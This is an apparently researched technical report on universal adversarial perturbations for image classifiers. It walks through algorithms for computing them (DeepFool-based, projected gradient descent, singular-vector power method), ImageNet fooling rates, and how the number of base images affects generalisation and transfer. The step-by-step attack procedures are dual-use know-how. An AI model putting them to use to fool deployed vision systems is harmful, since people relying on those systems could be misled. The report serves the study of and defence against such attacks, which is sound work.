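# Universal adversarial perturbations: how the choice of base images affects generalisation and transfer

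## What a universal perturbation is and how one is computed for many images

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, the change is a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels, often too weak for a person to notice. An attacker usually computes a separate pattern for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation (universal perturbation for short) is a single pattern that makes a classifier err on a large share of the images an attacker adds it to. An attacker who has one can add it to new images without further computation. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Universal adversarial perturbations* and found such patterns for six well-known classifiers of the time.

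Researchers can't optimise a pattern over every image, so they compute it over a collection called the base set and hope that it works on other images. The base set can contain one image or many thousands, and its images can all show dogs, a thousand different things, or nothing recognisable. These choices affect how well the pattern works on images outside the base set and on models other than the one used to compute it.

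### Classifiers, losses and budgets

A computer represents a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers. An image classifier f turns that list into one raw score, or logit, per class, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, has ten. Most work on universal perturbations concerns convolutional networks, which scan the picture with small learned filters.

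A loss is a number that measures how badly the logits fit a given label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, converts the logits into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the label's probability. It is near zero when the classifier is almost certain of the label and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which gives how fast the loss changes as each of the picture's 150,528 numbers increases slightly. A small step along the gradient raises the loss fastest, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers it fastest.

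In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label and so raises the loss for the original label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen class t, such as "bird", and so lowers the loss for t. The fooling rate, used for untargeted attacks, is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation. The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that the classifier assigns to t.

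Any classifier will err if the attacker can change the picture without limit, so every attack has a budget ε, the largest size it allows for the perturbation δ. Most attacks measure size with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Capping it limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate that change in one corner. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, so capping it at ε lets every pixel change by up to ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with pixel values running up to 255, allowed an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 or an ℓ∞ norm of 10. Each is about 4% of the corresponding norm of the average image in their validation set, about 50,000 for ℓ2 and 250 for ℓ∞. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and allowed an ℓ2 norm of 6.0 or an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255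 on ImageNet pictures. On the 255 scale those are about 1,530 and 8, which are slightly tighter limits.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation of why such small changes are enough. They considered a score that is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Raising each pixel by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative, increases the score by ε·m·n. The ℓ∞ budget stays at ε however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with their number, so 150,528 tiny changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its contributions to the score cancel. For a real network, they replaced the weights with the gradient and moved each pixel by ε according to the gradient's sign.

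### One perturbation for many images

For a single image x, a targeted attacker looks for the δ within budget that makes loss(f(x + δ), t) as small as possible. The result is a single-image perturbation. A universal perturbation has to serve all K images x₁, …, x_K of the base set at once, so the attacker minimises the average:

minimise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: (1/K) · Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ + δ), t)

In principle the average should run over all natural images; the base set is a sample of them. With K = 1 the formula reduces to the single-image attack. Park and colleagues say the only technical difference between the universal and single-image attacks is that the universal attack uses one vector for all inputs.

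Requiring one perturbation to work on many images weakens the attack. A single-image attack could also choose that perturbation, so on any given image it can at best match the optimal one for that image. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note in *Universal Adversarial Training* that earlier universal attacks on ImageNet used an ℓ∞ budget of 10, whereas an untargeted single-image attack often needs only 2 to do considerable damage.

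An untargeted attack maximises the average loss for the original labels. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the optimiser could raise the average by making the classifier wildly wrong about one image while having little effect on the others. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a fixed value, beyond which that image cannot raise the average further. A targeted attack does not have this problem because it minimises the loss for t, which cannot fall below zero.

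The first algorithm, from 2016, went through the base set one image at a time. Much later work, including that of Park and Shafahi, uses mini-batch projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied the single-image form of this method in detail, and Shafahi and colleagues adapted it to universal perturbations.

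1. Begin with δ = 0 and draw a batch from the base set, say 128 images. If the base set is smaller than that, use all of it.
2. Add the current δ to every image in the batch, run the results through the classifier, and compute the gradient of each image's loss with respect to δ.
3. Average these gradients. What the images have in common survives the averaging, and much of what they do not share cancels or shrinks.
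4. Move δ a small step against the average gradient for a targeted attack, or along it for an untargeted one. Under an ℓ∞ budget, many implementations keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel by the same amount.
5. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest pattern that does not. For ℓ2 this means shrinking the whole pattern until its norm is ε. For ℓ∞ it means cutting each pixel change back to the range from −ε to ε.
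6. Draw the next batch and repeat, for several passes through the base set.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Park and colleagues used batches of 128 or 256 images and up to 100 passes, and found that the exact settings mattered little as long as the step size was reasonable and the run was long enough. With the entire training set as the base set, about five passes seemed to be enough. Shafahi and colleagues ran the untargeted version on a CIFAR-10 network with 5,000 training images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8. The network classified 95.2% of the test images correctly without the perturbation and 13.8% with it. None of these test images had been used to compute the perturbation.

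### What averaging over more images does

A small calculation helps explain why a pattern can work on images that the attacker never used. It is this report's own illustration and does not come from a published experiment.

Treat the loss as linear in δ. For each image, let gᵢ be the vector of length 1 that points the way the attacker wants to go: against the gradient in a targeted attack, along it in an untargeted one. Suppose that every gᵢ has the form

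gᵢ = √ρ · s + √(1−ρ) · pᵢ

where s is a direction that all images share and pᵢ is private to image i. All these directions have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, says how much the images have in common; it equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors of any two images.

Now average over K images. The shared part keeps its length √ρ, since it points the same way every time. The private parts point in K different directions, and their average has a length of only √((1−ρ)/K). By Pythagoras the whole average has length √(ρ + (1−ρ)/K). Let δ point along this average and use the full budget. Its effect on an image, per unit of budget, is the cosine of the angle between δ and that image's own vector:

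- on an image in the base set: √(ρ + (1−ρ)/K)
- on an unseen image: ρ / √(ρ + (1−ρ)/K)

For ρ = 0.1 this gives:

| K | Effect on base images | Effect on unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

With one image, the attacker uses the whole budget on what works for that image, and nine tenths of the pattern (in squared length) has no effect on any other image. With two, the budget has to cover both private directions, so the effect on both base images drops. A larger part of δ then lies along s, the only part that affects a new image. As K grows, the values in both columns approach √ρ, about 0.32, because the perturbation becomes almost purely shared and affects base images and new ones about equally.

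The number of images needed depends on ρ. The shared and private parts of δ are equally long when K = (1−ρ)/ρ, which is 9 images for ρ = 0.1 and 99 for ρ = 0.01. The ceiling is also lower for ρ = 0.01, at 0.1. If the images shared nothing (ρ = 0), a larger base set would weaken the pattern on its own images without strengthening it on others.

In real classifiers, some directions change the labels of many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images on the CaffeNet network and looked for directions that recurred among them. They kept the 100 strongest and tested a random mixture of these, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, on new images. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random pattern of the same norm. A universal perturbation optimised in the normal way changed 85%. The single direction s in the illustration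 therefore stands for a family of directions, and optimising gives a much more effective one than mixing them at random.

A theorem from another field strengthens the sampling argument. In *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026) study neural networks that recover messages from noisy radio signals, and they use the same objective with N received signals in place of K images. They prove that the angle between the leading direction estimated from N samples and the true one shrinks roughly as 1/√N, provided the gradients are limited in size and one shared direction is clearly stronger than the next. In the illustration, the angle between δ and s shrinks at the same rate once K is large. They also bound the gap between the average loss on the sample and the average loss over all signals by a term in 1/√N. This second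 bound holds for a perturbation fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover one that an attacker has tuned to that same sample, which is where overfitting is a concern.

The linear picture leaves a good deal out. Its table lists effects on the loss, whereas a fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes. A label changes only when the effect is large enough to move the image across a decision boundary, the surface where two classes have equal scores. Some images are much closer to a boundary than others, so a drop in effect from 0.40 to 0.32 might lower the fooling rate a lot or hardly at all. The picture also gives every pair of images the same ρ, although two photographs of terriers probably have more in common than a photograph of a terrier and one of a lorry.

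Networks are also not linear over the distances that adversarial perturbations cover. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they apply different linear functions in different regions of pixel space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its gradient-sign perturbation did not lie in the same linear region, and that the network was markedly less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in random ones. Mądry and colleagues found that strong perturbations correlate less with the initial gradient as the allowed perturbation size grows, and that some point partly against it. The algorithm above therefore recomputes the gradient at each step.

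In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) first assumed that decision boundaries are flat. They set the distance from each image to its nearest boundary at 1 and supposed that the shortest routes from the images to the boundary all lie near a subspace of m dimensions. Some perturbation of length about √m will then change most labels, if the attacker can choose whether to add or subtract it for each image. Random noise would need a length of about √d, where d is the number of pixel values, so the universal perturbation is much smaller than the noise when m is much smaller than d. But in deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, and the length that the flat model guarantees is too large to explain how vulnerable these classifiers are. The most important omission from the flat model may be curvature, which they added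 in a second model. If the boundary bends round many images in the same directions, a step in one of those directions crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat boundary. They proved that small universal perturbations exist under that condition and found such shared curved directions in the networks they examined. A later review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), reports that universal perturbations have most of their energy in these directions.

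Averaging still leaves a pattern that must work on many images with less room for what is peculiar to each, whether the shared directions come from slope or from curvature. The illustration cannot predict actual rates. It may also be too simple for small base sets, where images could interact in ways that independent private directions do not capture. Park and colleagues raise this possibility after an experiment with random pairs.

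### Three meanings of "generalisation"

Suppose an attacker computes a universal perturbation on network A from 500 photographs. The perturbation generalises to unseen images if it also works on network A for photographs outside the 500. The illustration above concerns only this kind of generalisation.

A perturbation computed on network A transfers if it also works on network B, which somebody else trained separately. Network A is then the source model and B the target model (distinct from the target class t). Researchers often don't distinguish transfer from generalisation to new images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "doubly universal" because they worked to some extent on new images and on new networks. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) use "generalization" for both in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*.

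Park and colleagues use "generalization" in another sense when they write that universal perturbations contain little "signal for generalization". They ask whether the patterns carry enough information about the real classes for a new classifier to learn from. The test comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). For each training image, the researcher picks a random class t, adds a perturbation that makes an existing network classify the image as t, and labels it t. A photograph of a dog might now have an invisible pattern and the label "bird". The labels look wrong to a person, and only the perturbations connect them to the images. The researcher then trains a new classifier from scratch on this set and tests it on normal, correctly labelled images. Its accuracy on those images is the perturbation-only accuracy. With ten equally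 common classes, guessing would give 10%.

A perturbation that works on unseen images may not transfer to other networks or help train a new classifier. For example, network A might raise its "bird" score whenever a certain stripe pattern is added to a picture, although no real bird has such stripes. A perturbation made of those stripes would work on every unseen image, but it would fail on a network without this quirk, and a new classifier could learn nothing about birds from it. Conversely, a pattern made for one photograph may be useless on all others and still mislead several networks on that photograph. Thousands of such patterns, each for a different image, might together teach a new classifier a great deal. A larger base set can therefore improve results on unseen images while making the perturbation worse at transferring to other networks or at training a new classifier, and a result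 on one of these measures is poor evidence about the others.

The third question relies on a distinction between robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average over normal data. It is robust if it stays useful even after an attacker makes the most damaging change to the image that the budget allows. A non-robust feature is useful on normal images, but a small perturbation can break or reverse its correlation with the label.

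Consider a made-up task of telling cats from dogs, where an attacker can change each pixel by at most two grey levels. Pointed ears are a robust feature, because changes that small can't remove them. Suppose cat photographs also tend to contain a fine checkerboard texture, one grey level up and one down, which is too faint for a person to see, and dog photographs tend to have the same texture with light and dark swapped. A classifier trained only to get labels right will tend to use this texture, since it predicts the label. But it is a non-robust feature, because an attacker can reverse the checkerboard in a cat picture by changing each pixel by two levels, so that the texture indicates "dog" while the ears still indicate "cat". Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary networks rely heavily on such features, and that single-image perturbations transfer because separately trained networks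 learn similar ones.

The relabelling test does not isolate such features perfectly. A small perturbation might make a cat's ears very slightly more dog-like, even though it cannot remove them, and a new classifier could learn to detect that change over thousands of training images. Researchers call this robust feature leakage. It matters most when the perturbation-only accuracy is low, because weak leakage might then account for much of that accuracy.

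## The first experiments: base sets of 500 to 10,000 images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released the first study of universal perturbations in 2016 and published it at a computer-vision conference in 2017. Their base sets contained 500 to 10,000 ImageNet images.

### The 2016 algorithm

Their algorithm builds up the perturbation δ from many small updates, each computed for one image. It has no loss function and does no averaging.

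1. Begin with δ = 0 and choose a fooling rate to reach on the base set.
2. Take the next base image x and run x + δ through the classifier. If the label already differs from the label of x, go on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r, in ℓ2 norm, that gives x + δ + r a different label. This push takes the image just across the nearest decision boundary.
4. Add r to δ and bring the result back within the budget, as in the gradient method.
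5. After a full pass, count the base images whose label has changed. Stop if their share has reached the chosen rate, and otherwise make another pass.

For step 3 they used DeepFool, a method they had developed earlier. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, moves the image to the decision boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

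An update that moves one image across a decision boundary can move an earlier one back, so the algorithm usually needs several passes. It compares the classifier's labels before and after the perturbation, so the attacker needs images but not their correct labels. Because it skips images whose label has already changed, no single image can dominate the optimisation, as one could if the attacker maximised an uncapped average loss. The resulting perturbation also depends on the order of the images.

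### Results with 10,000 images

The main experiment used 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set, about ten per class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then added each perturbation to the 50,000 images of the validation set, which they had not used to compute it. The table gives the fooling rates in per cent for an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and an ℓ2 budget of 2,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Network | ℓ∞, base set | ℓ∞, unseen | ℓ2, base set | ℓ2, unseen |
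|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1 | 93.3 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| VGG-F | 93.8 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| VGG-16 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 77.8 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8 | 78.9 | 82.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 88.5 |

The perturbations worked almost as well on unseen images as on the base images. The largest gap was 2.4 percentage points, and in three of the twelve comparisons the perturbation fooled the classifier slightly more often on the unseen images. A fooling rate of about 80% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.4 points, so VGG-16's gap of 0.2 points could easily be chance. GoogLeNet's gap of 1.9 points under the ℓ∞ budget is too large for that and probably reflects some overfitting.

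With 10,000 images, very little of the pattern is specific to the base set. With the same algorithm and budget, adding more images would probably raise the fooling rate on unseen images by a point or two at most. The images that keep their labels do so for some other reason, such as the size of the budget or the point at which the search stopped. A small gap between the fooling rates on base and unseen images does not by itself make a perturbation strong, since random noise, which isn't fitted to any images, has no gap.

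The comparison may hide a little overfitting. The base images, unlike the validation images, came from the networks' training data. Networks usually fit their training images more closely, which could make the predicted labels for those images harder to change. That would lower the fooling rates on the base set and might explain why VGG-F, under the ℓ2 budget, was easier to fool on unseen images.

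### Smaller base sets

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the computation on GoogLeNet with smaller base sets of 500 to 4,000 images and plotted the fooling rate on the validation set. With 500 images, the perturbation fooled more than 30% of unseen images. According to *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), their curve implies that a rate of around 60% takes about 3,000 images. With 10,000 images, the rate on GoogLeNet was about 80% under either norm. Going from 500 to 3,000 images therefore added roughly 30 percentage points, and the next 7,000 images added about 20.

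*Universal adversarial perturbations* stressed that 500 images is fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The 30% fooling rate alone does not show that the perturbation worked on classes missing from the base set. A random draw of 500 images would cover about 390 classes, and a perturbation that worked only on those classes could still reach 30%. Fooling rates also vary widely between classes. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) used a different attack that fooled VGG-16 on 46% of images on average, with rates below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37.

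The curve also depends partly on the algorithm, because the images share more information than the 2016 algorithm extracted from them. In the linear illustration above, a success rate that still climbs after 3,000 images would suggest that images share very little, with ρ around one in a thousand. But Liu and colleagues later reached about 90% on three networks with 500 images, and *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found on ResNet-50 that base-set size mattered little, even at 100 images. Even *Fast-UAP* (2019), a faster variant of the 2016 algorithm, cut the number of images needed for a 60% success rate on ResNet-50 from about 6,500 to about 2,500.

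One likely reason is the stopping rule. The algorithm stops once it has fooled enough of the base set, and with 500 images it may reach that threshold largely through updates that work only on those images. The published curve shows results only for unseen images, so it cannot confirm this.

### What joint computation adds

An attacker could also compute a separate perturbation for each base image and add them up. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on CaffeNet, along with random noise, the average ImageNet picture, and the perturbation of one randomly picked image, computed with DeepFool and then with the gradient-sign method. They scaled every pattern to the same norm. On a poster about the study, they report a fooling rate of 45% for the best of these five alternatives, compared with 85% for the universal perturbation.

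The sum is the most informative of these comparisons because it uses the same images and the same kind of perturbation as the joint computation. It still scored at least 40 points lower, whereas in a linear network the two methods would give nearly the same direction. The joint computation finds each new perturbation after applying the earlier ones, so it can build on them or correct them. When the perturbations are computed independently and then added, many may cancel, because the shortest way out of one class can point in the opposite direction to the shortest way out of another.

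Random noise did far worse than the universal perturbation. By the √d rule, noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on most ImageNet images, ten times the universal perturbation's budget. "Universal adversarial perturbations" relates this gap to why such perturbations exist, arguing that if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, no universal perturbation could do much better than noise.

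### Dominant labels

The attack was untargeted, so no labels were chosen in advance, but the fooled images were concentrated in certain classes rather than spread over all thousand. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from class i to class j whenever the perturbation caused most images of class i to be classified as j. The graph had separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster led to a single label, which the researchers called a dominant label. One cluster contained household objects such as refrigerators, wardrobes, televisions and quilts.

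Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. (2017) suggested that dominant labels, the few classes to which most perturbed images are assigned, occupy large regions of pixel space and are therefore easy to reach from many places. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) gave some evidence for this in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*. When they drew random points in pixel space with the norm of a typical photograph, the classifier assigned them to the same dominant labels. These labels differ between classifiers, so they do not follow from what the objects look like.

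Later work suggests that the dominant label comes from the perturbation itself. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports that, for its own attack, the most common label among the fooled images is the one the network gives to the perturbation alone. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (2021) found that the average logits of the perturbed images are roughly proportional to the logits for the perturbation alone, and treats the dominant label as a target that emerges during the search. This explanation and the one based on large class regions can both be true, since a search might settle on a class with a large region because a pattern of that class is the easiest to make. In either case, an untargeted universal attack behaves much like a targeted one. Park and colleagues, who studied only targeted perturbations, therefore expect that their findings may carry over to untargeted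 ones.

### Shared directions at the decision boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' first explanation for universal perturbations concerns the orientation of decision boundaries. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal, the direction the boundary faces at that point. They computed these normals for CaffeNet, scaled them to length 1 and put them side by side in a matrix. They then calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the normals are concentrated along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The singular values fell much faster than they do for random directions, which means that most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than pixel space.

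The 100 recurring directions described earlier are the first 100 singular vectors of this matrix. The authors thought the subspace partly explains why a few hundred base images are enough to make a perturbation that works on other images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports a similar concentration of single-image perturbations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

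Even when all the normals lie on a single line, one fixed pattern may fail to fool most images. In a linear classifier with two equally common classes, a step along the normal takes images on one side across the boundary but moves those on the other side further from it, so the pattern can fool only half the images.

The curvature analysis of 2017 removes this difficulty. Where a boundary bends round an image, as the inside of a bowl surrounds a marble, a sideways step at right angles to the shortest route reaches it in either direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues again set the shortest distance at 1 and wrote κ for the amount of bending. If the boundaries near most images bend by at least κ along most directions of one shared m-dimensional subspace, then some perturbation with a length of about

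1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

fools most of them. (The first term also has a factor that depends on the desired fooling rate.) The second term is the length of the sideways step. For κ = 0.01 it is 10, whereas a sideways step would never cross a flat boundary. The first term allows for a direction that happens to point slightly away from the boundary, and it shrinks as the subspace grows. With m = 100 it is also 10, for a total of about 20. Random noise on a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, would need a length of about 55.

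The proof also implies that a random vector from the shared subspace should work as a universal perturbation. The researchers tested this on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they computed the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary curves nearby. They averaged the 100 matrices and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. On average, the boundaries near 1,000 validation images curved the same way along these directions. Random vectors from this subspace, with a fifth of the norm that random noise needs, fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images, and random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

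This is good evidence that 100 images can reveal what thousands have in common, at least for a small network with ten classes. The comparison with 2,000 images somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the method takes a whole matrix from each image, while the older algorithm takes one perturbation vector at a time. For ImageNet, the paper shows cross-sections of the decision boundary but no fooling rate. On CaffeNet, the boundary was strongly curved along a perturbation from the 2016 algorithm, which does not use curvature, and almost flat along random directions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) also found that different images largely share the same curved directions. However, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* notes that curved boundaries are not in general easier to attack than flat ones, and describes the link in neural networks as an apparent correlation.

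### The same images in a different order

The same base set can produce different perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the 2016 algorithm five times on GoogLeNet, shuffling the same images each time. The five patterns looked alike in style, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1. This is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for patterns that are identical up to scale and 0 for patterns at right angles. They concluded that a network has many different universal perturbations. Their curvature analysis gives a reason, since random vectors from a high-dimensional subspace are nearly perpendicular.

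Park and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the patterns they computed. They think it more likely that different universal perturbations contain much the same signal, and doubt that an inner product of pixel values is the right measure of similarity. Shifting a finely detailed pattern by a few pixels puts its light and dark areas out of line with the original, so the inner product can fall to almost zero even though every shape is still there. In one test, universal perturbations kept some of their effect on the classifier after shifts of various sizes, while single-image perturbations fell to chance level once the shift exceeded eight pixels. Starting the search from different points produced similar-looking patterns, and adding a penalty for similarity inside the network mostly rearranged the same shapes.

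An inner product of 0.1 is not especially low. Two patterns of pure noise with 150,528 numbers each would typically have an inner product of about 0.003, so perturbations near the 0.1 limit would be far more similar than chance would explain. However, Park and colleagues aimed every run at the same class, which makes similar results more likely than in an untargeted search. Some evidence also points to real variety. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on images carrying ten different universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled the network on 76.2% of the validation images, compared with 93.7% before. But the training also changed the network, so the new perturbation may exploit a weakness that the original network did not have.

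## How few images are enough

The 2016 algorithm needed about 3,000 base images to fool GoogLeNet on 60% of unseen images. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets reached 60% on a different network, VGG-19, with 64 base images, and 56% with 16. They looked for the pattern that most disturbs one of the network's inner layers, without using labels or decision boundaries. They assumed that a large disturbance in that layer would change the prediction.

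### The singular-vector method

A network computes its logits in a series of layers, each of which turns the list of numbers from the previous layer into a new list. The layers between the picture and the logits are hidden layers. Write h(x) for the numbers that one hidden layer produces for a picture x. The Jacobian J(x) is a matrix with a row for each of these numbers and a column for each pixel value. Each entry gives how fast that layer output changes as that pixel value increases. For a small perturbation δ,

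h(x + δ) − h(x) ≈ J(x)δ

To disturb the layer as much as the budget allows, an attacker should therefore choose the δ that makes J(x)δ largest. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it stretches by different factors, called singular values. The best δ lies along the direction with the largest factor, the leading singular vector. Any other δ of the same length has a component along directions that J(x) stretches less, so it disturbs the layer less.

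That description applies when the ℓ2 norm measures both the perturbation and the disturbance. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead limited the perturbation by its ℓ∞ norm and measured the disturbance by the q-norm, the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the changes. They mostly used q = 10, which gives the largest changes most of the weight. The leading singular vector is then the δ within the ℓ∞ limit that maximises the q-norm of the disturbance.

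To find one pattern for K images, they stacked the K Jacobians on top of one another. Multiplying the tall matrix by δ gives the disturbances of all the images in one long list, so its leading singular vector maximises

Σᵢ (‖J(xᵢ)δ‖_q)^q

This sum does not use labels. Unlike gradients averaged over images, the images' contributions to the sum cannot cancel one another, because in the linear approximation −δ disturbs a layer exactly as much as δ.

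The stacked matrix is far too large to store. For the first pooling layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, it would take about 30 terabytes. The power method finds the leading singular vector using only products of the matrix with a vector:

1. Begin with a random δ.
2. Compute Jδ, the disturbance that δ causes in the layer for every image in the batch.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose of J. This gives a new pattern in pixel space, in which the directions that J stretches most have grown most.
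4. Scale the pattern back to the budget and return to step 2.

Standard deep-learning software can compute both products without writing out the matrix. With ℓ2 norms, each round multiplies the part of δ along each singular vector by the square of its singular value. If the largest singular value is twice the next one, the leading part grows at least four times as much as any other part in each round, and at least a million times as much over ten rounds. Other norms also require reweighting the entries. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this step keeps the sign of each pixel change and sets its size to the maximum allowed.

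### Results with 16 and 64 images

Khrulkov and Oseledets drew 64 images at random, used the same 64 for every network, and tested the resulting patterns on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The best patterns fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the validation images, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet50 on 44%.

These rates show that a perturbation can fool images from classes absent from its base set, which the 500-image result of the 2016 algorithm left open. A set of 64 images can cover at most 64 of the 1,000 classes, and those classes make up at most 6.4% of the validation images. With a fooling rate of 60%, more than half of all validation images must have been fooled even though their classes were absent from the base set.

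The batch-size test used VGG-19 and its second pooling layer. With 16 images the fooling rate was already 56%, and larger batches made little difference. Swapping in new images between rounds of the power method also had almost no effect.

Part of the reason may be that a Jacobian depends more on the network's weights than on the picture, especially in early layers. The best layer for ResNet50 was named "conv1" and appears to be the first convolution, before any non-linear step. A convolution is linear, so its Jacobian is the same for every picture. If "conv1" is that first convolution, Khrulkov and Oseledets could have reached 44% on ResNet50 without any images. The Jacobian of VGG-19's second pooling layer does depend on the picture, but only through a few non-linear steps. Each image also contributes a whole matrix, with one row for every number in the layer, whereas the gradient of a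 loss is a single vector.

The fooling rate depends a good deal on the choice of layer. On VGG-19, it ranged from 33% to 60% across the four layers with reported results. The second pooling layer had the highest rate but the smallest singular value, so the size of the disturbance was a poor guide to the best layer. An attacker therefore needs another way to choose the layer, which can take many more images than computing the perturbation. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, computed each pattern from 256 images but used another 5,000 to choose the layer and the value of q.

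### How far the comparison with 3,000 images holds

The figures of 3,000 and 64 images come from different networks, so their ratio only roughly compares how many images the two methods need. The 2016 algorithm found GoogLeNet and VGG-19 about equally easy to fool when it had 10,000 images, which makes the comparison more reasonable.

Khrulkov and Oseledets also ran both methods on VGG-19, where the singular-vector method did much better with a small base set. It fooled the network on about 60% of the validation images using 32 base images and took about one minute. The 2016 algorithm reached roughly 20% with 128 images and took about ten minutes. They did not run the older algorithm on VGG-19 with thousands of images, so how many it would need to reach 60% there is unknown.

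The singular-vector method also stops improving sooner. With q = 5, its fooling rate on VGG-19 levelled off at about 63%, whereas the 2016 algorithm reached 78% with 10,000 images and the same budget. Sixteen images bring the singular-vector method close to its limit, so an attacker who wants a higher fooling rate needs a different method. The linear approximation probably accounts for some of the shortfall, since the method uses only the Jacobians at the unperturbed images.

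Fooling rates are often lower on newer networks. Kuvshinova and colleagues applied the singular-vector method to nine networks with 256 images and the same budget, and got fooling rates from 13% on EfficientNetB3 to 50% on ResNet-101. The rates were 26% and 31% on two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On ResNet-152 the method reached 36%, compared with 84% for the 2016 algorithm with 10,000 images. They also found that low values of q worked better on most networks, the opposite of the earlier result on VGG-19.

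Kuvshinova and colleagues also tested the gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues, which did worse on every network, with rates from 8% to 19%. They blame the small base set and suggest that gradient descent needs more images than there are classes. That can't be a general rule, since Liu and colleagues did well with 500 images, half the number of classes. The baseline's search method may have mattered more. Still, researchers who optimise a loss have not generally switched to tiny base sets. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) tests transfer with perturbations made from 10,000 images and from 500.

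### Why a small sample can stand for all images

Khrulkov and Oseledets assumed that a random batch would give nearly the same vector as the whole dataset, and supported this only by experiment. A proof that a random batch is enough must show that the leading vector for all images fools many of them, and that the batch gives nearly the same vector.

As in the earlier linear illustration, each image has a direction uᵢ of length 1, such as its normalised gradient, and we judge a pattern v of length 1 by its cosine with uᵢ. We choose the v with the largest average squared cosine over all images and call that average λ. This v is the leading singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the uᵢ. In the illustration, v is the shared direction s, and λ is ρ.

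Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that such a v must act on a reasonable share of images if λ is large. The argument is short. No squared cosine can exceed 1, so a few images cannot produce a high average by themselves. The share of images whose cosine with v is at least α, in either direction, must be at least

(λ − α²) / (1 − α²)

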